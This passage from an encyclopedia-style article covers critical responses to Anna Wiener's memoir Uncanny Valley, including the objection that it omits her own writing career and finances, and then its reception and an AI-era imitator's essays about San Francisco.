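Bergman makes the point more precisely by reading the memoir as an unacknowledged *Künstlerroman*, a story about how somebody becomes an artist, that leaves out most of the art. Wiener mentions a "handful of reviews" in passing but never the n+1 piece, which she wrote and published during the years the book covers. Bergman wishes Wiener had grappled with the fact that Silicon Valley gave her a subject as well as a salary. Wiener is frank about money, though. She says she emptied her savings to buy her GitHub shares, which brought her about $200,000, or roughly two years' pay.

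Wiener came closest to replying when she told Vice that in her twenties she would never have guessed that she would write full-time. That explains the early chapters, in which she is a support worker with vague literary hopes, but not the ending. "I wanted a change, and I wanted to write," she writes of leaving GitHub. By then she had sold the book and Universal had optioned it, so leaving was much safer than that sentence suggests. Harris and Bergman are right that something is missing, and it matters because the memoir is otherwise so exact about what people earned and what they could afford to do.

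### Standing and influence

These objections did not hurt the book much. *Anna Wiener* notes that it became a bestseller and was one of the *New York Times*' ten best books of 2020. In May 2020, Farrell chose it as one of five books for a course he was planning on the politics of information, alongside Francis Spufford's *Red Plenty*, a novel about Soviet economic planning. In *Our Silicon Valley, Ourselves*, Kneese reviewed it with five other books and placed it among recent memoirs by women in or near the industry, which use intimate stories to make broad criticisms of technology companies.

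The memoir also has at least one imitator. In *Please Scan Me (Field Notes from A.I. Country)*, Moller introduces a series of personal essays about San Francisco's AI scene, which she says was inspired by *Uncanny Valley*, and hopes to write something similar for the AI era. Her path was a little like Wiener's. She left a job in a Yale biology lab that paid less than $40,000 a year, moved west in September 2025 and decided to start a company in an industry she barely understood. In the first essay, she meets a founder at a party whose software replaces call-centre workers. When she asks how he feels about that, he says the workers don't like those jobs anyway.
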